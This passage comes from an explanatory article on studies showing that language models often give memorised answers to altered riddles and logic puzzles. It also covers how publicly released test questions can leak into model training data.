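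The researchers put each of the 60 questions to nine models ten times, producing 5,400 replies. They asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and called the questions "word problems" rather than riddles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the replies, and its marks closely matched those of a person who checked 240 of them.

On average, the models correctly answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles but only 50.7% of the literal twins. Of their errors on the twins, 90.8% came from looking for a trick. These figures count any answer that logically works as correct. The stricter scheme the researchers had planned, which allowed one answer per question, led to the same conclusion.

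The researchers also gave six of the questions, three of each kind, to each of 100 adults, who wrote their answers on paper with no time limit. People showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5% of the riddles right and 80.5% of the twins. The comparison on riddles isn't quite fair, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle but couldn't do the same for models. The twins are a better comparison, since they were probably new to both people and models.

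To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The table shows the share of riddles each model completed almost exactly, alongside its raw accuracy.

| Model | Riddles recalled almost exactly | Genuine riddles correct | Literal twins correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
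| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |

These raw figures differ slightly from the paper's fitted estimates.

The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and to fail its twin. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the twin. If a model would otherwise have a 50% chance of answering correctly, that increase changes its chance to about 59% on the original and 43% on the twin. This is good evidence that memorisation does harm, but the effect is modest next to the average gap of 34 percentage points, so recall, at least as this test measures it, explains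 only part of that gap.

The differences between models also complicate the memorisation account. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recalled the same share of the riddles, but Gemini answered far more of the twins correctly. Evidently, a model can memorise a riddle without always giving the old answer to its twin. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though Google may have trained Gemini on altered riddles. Among the other eight models, the three that recalled the fewest riddles did best on the twins, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better than the larger Opus.

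A model that went purely by resemblance would also score much lower than 50.7%. The models looked for a trick in 82.7% of their answers to the riddles but only 49.7% of their answers to the twins, so the altered words made a difference. The paper's conclusion that models "do not evaluate problem content" when deciding whether to look for a trick is therefore too strong. The content does affect their answers, but the familiar form often outweighs it.

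### Puzzles with the difficulty removed

No model in the Princeton study used extended reasoning, which might have helped. Malek and colleagues did test reasoning models, using 97 well-known logic puzzles that they had edited by hand, changing as little as possible, to make the answers obvious. They call the edited puzzles "unpuzzles".

In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, because the three counts always have different remainders after division by 3. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, and since subtracting 1 and adding 2 have the same effect on the remainder, the three remainders stay different. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts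 would both be 0 and so have the same remainder.

The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow chameleons can simply pair off, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that this was possible, but it used the remainder argument from the original puzzle, which shows only that the remainders don't rule out an all-maroon island. Its solution missed the pairing, though someone grading only the final answer would give it full credit.

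Every model did worse on the unpuzzles than on the harder originals. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, o1 from 86.7% to 59.8%, and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. Human markers found material carried over from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. Of those, 22 gave a wrong answer and nearly copied the original solution. Reasoning models therefore do better on unpuzzles but still make the same kind of error.

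Malek and colleagues then took 64 of the unpuzzles and changed the setting but kept the logic. The chameleons, for example, became fans of three football clubs. If a model fails an unpuzzle because it can't do the reasoning, the new setting shouldn't help. These are the percentages correct for five of the nine models they tested this way:

| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
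|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine did better in the new setting, which suggests that the familiar wording contributed to their errors. On these 64 puzzles, o3 did about as well on the unpuzzles as on the originals.

Both comparisons probably exaggerate the effect, though. The unpuzzle writers were told to check that large models still got the unpuzzles wrong, and to try again if the models got them right. For the new settings, the researchers kept generating versions until a model solved one. As a result, the unpuzzles look harder for models than a fair sample would, and the new settings look easier. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size. *The Riddle Riddle* mentions no such filter, so its gap is probably the better estimate, but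 only for models that answer straight away.

Familiar wording can't explain all of the errors that Malek and colleagues found. In another task, a model had to pick which of four sets of true and false values made a logical formula true. The formulas were randomly generated, so there was no old solution to repeat. With up to four levels of nesting and 16 variables, o1 was always right. With up to 12 levels, it was right only 35% of the time, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers attribute the errors to slips that accumulate over many steps and to shortcuts such as eliminating options without working them out.

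### Other explanations for the errors

Perhaps the models are just correcting typing errors, as o3 may have done with Mollick's "can". One reader of his newsletter, One Useful Thing, admitted taking it for a typo too. Another suggested testing this by giving a model the original riddle with nearly every word misspelled. A chatbot that couldn't handle such mistakes would be much less useful, so the typo explanation is a fair defence of o3's answer to Mollick. Still, as a third reader pointed out, the best response to a suspected error is to ask what the person meant.

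The defence doesn't apply to Goodside's "emphatically male" wording. It also doesn't explain the cowboy who leaves on Monday, because that sentence makes sense as written.

People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer two without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that the surgeon errors have much the same cause, because the question triggers a learned answer too quickly. They consider the parallel suggestive but don't claim it proves that models think like people.

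The human comparison fits some of the errors better than others. A person who answers "two" has missed the wrong name, and a model that answers "the mother" may have missed the word "male" in the same way. Sonnet 4 didn't miss it but still gave the boy a second father. The Princeton results also suggest that people are less prone to such errors on altered riddles, where they scored 80.5% and the models scored 50.7%. The comparison is a good reason not to treat one slip as proof that a model can't reason, but it doesn't show that models are as reliable as people.

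Grzankowski and colleagues also distinguish between competence, which is what a system can do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. For example, a tired person may add up a bill wrongly but still know how to add. They treat the "strawberry" error as a performance error, more like a problem of perception than of thought. Xu and Ma's results weaken that example, because models counted no better when they received the letters separately. The altered puzzles are stronger support. GPT-4o solved many more of the unpuzzles once the chameleons and other familiar details were removed, so at least some of its failures were not due to a missing ability.

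The results of Malek and colleagues suggest that a model can both mimic its training data and reason, depending on the wording, although they claim that models "mimic training data rather than performing true reasoning". Grzankowski and colleagues add that being trained to predict the next word doesn't rule out reasoning, because predicting how a logical argument ends can itself be a reasoning task.

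The distinction has limits, because if every failure could count as a lapse in performance, no test could show that an ability was missing. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a bad enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence, but they don't say how bad it would have to be. An ability that fails whenever a question resembles a famous one is also much less useful to someone relying on the answer.

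### What happens to a question after it goes viral

In 2026 another easy question, not one of Goodside's, became popular as a test of chatbots. The user wants to wash their car at a car wash a short distance away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. A chatbot that recommends walking has given the usual advice about short trips and overlooked the purpose of this one. The mistake comes from common advice rather than from a famous riddle.

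Later models may have trained on online discussions of the question, which usually include the right answer. If one version of a model recommends walking and the next recommends driving, the newer one may be better at working out the purpose of a trip, or it may just have learned that the answer is "drive". Repeating the question can't show which explanation is right.

Changing the car wash question can show whether a model has learned that the car needs to be there or has only memorised the answer "drive". Someone who wants new tyres from a garage 50 metres away should also drive, and a model that has learned the general point should answer correctly. Someone who only wants to buy a gift voucher from the car wash should walk. A model that has memorised "drive" would get this wrong, for the same reason that earlier models gave the modified surgeon riddle its old answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro may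 have made a similar mistake when it chose 9.9 over 9.11 as the later software version.

Goodside's riddle now has the same problem. If a newer model answers "the father," testers should also give it the original riddle, in which the father dies in a crash, to check that it hasn't swapped one stock answer for another.

Larger tests can also lose their value this way. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, lists a public collection of altered riddles and paradoxes. *The Riddle Riddle* includes all 30 pairs with their answers, and Malek and colleagues have released their puzzles online. Publishing the questions lets other people check the results, but it also makes the questions available for training. For counting and logic, a program can avoid much of this problem by generating new questions at random and working out the answers. Altered riddles are harder to replace because someone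 has to write each new one and keep it private until the test is over.
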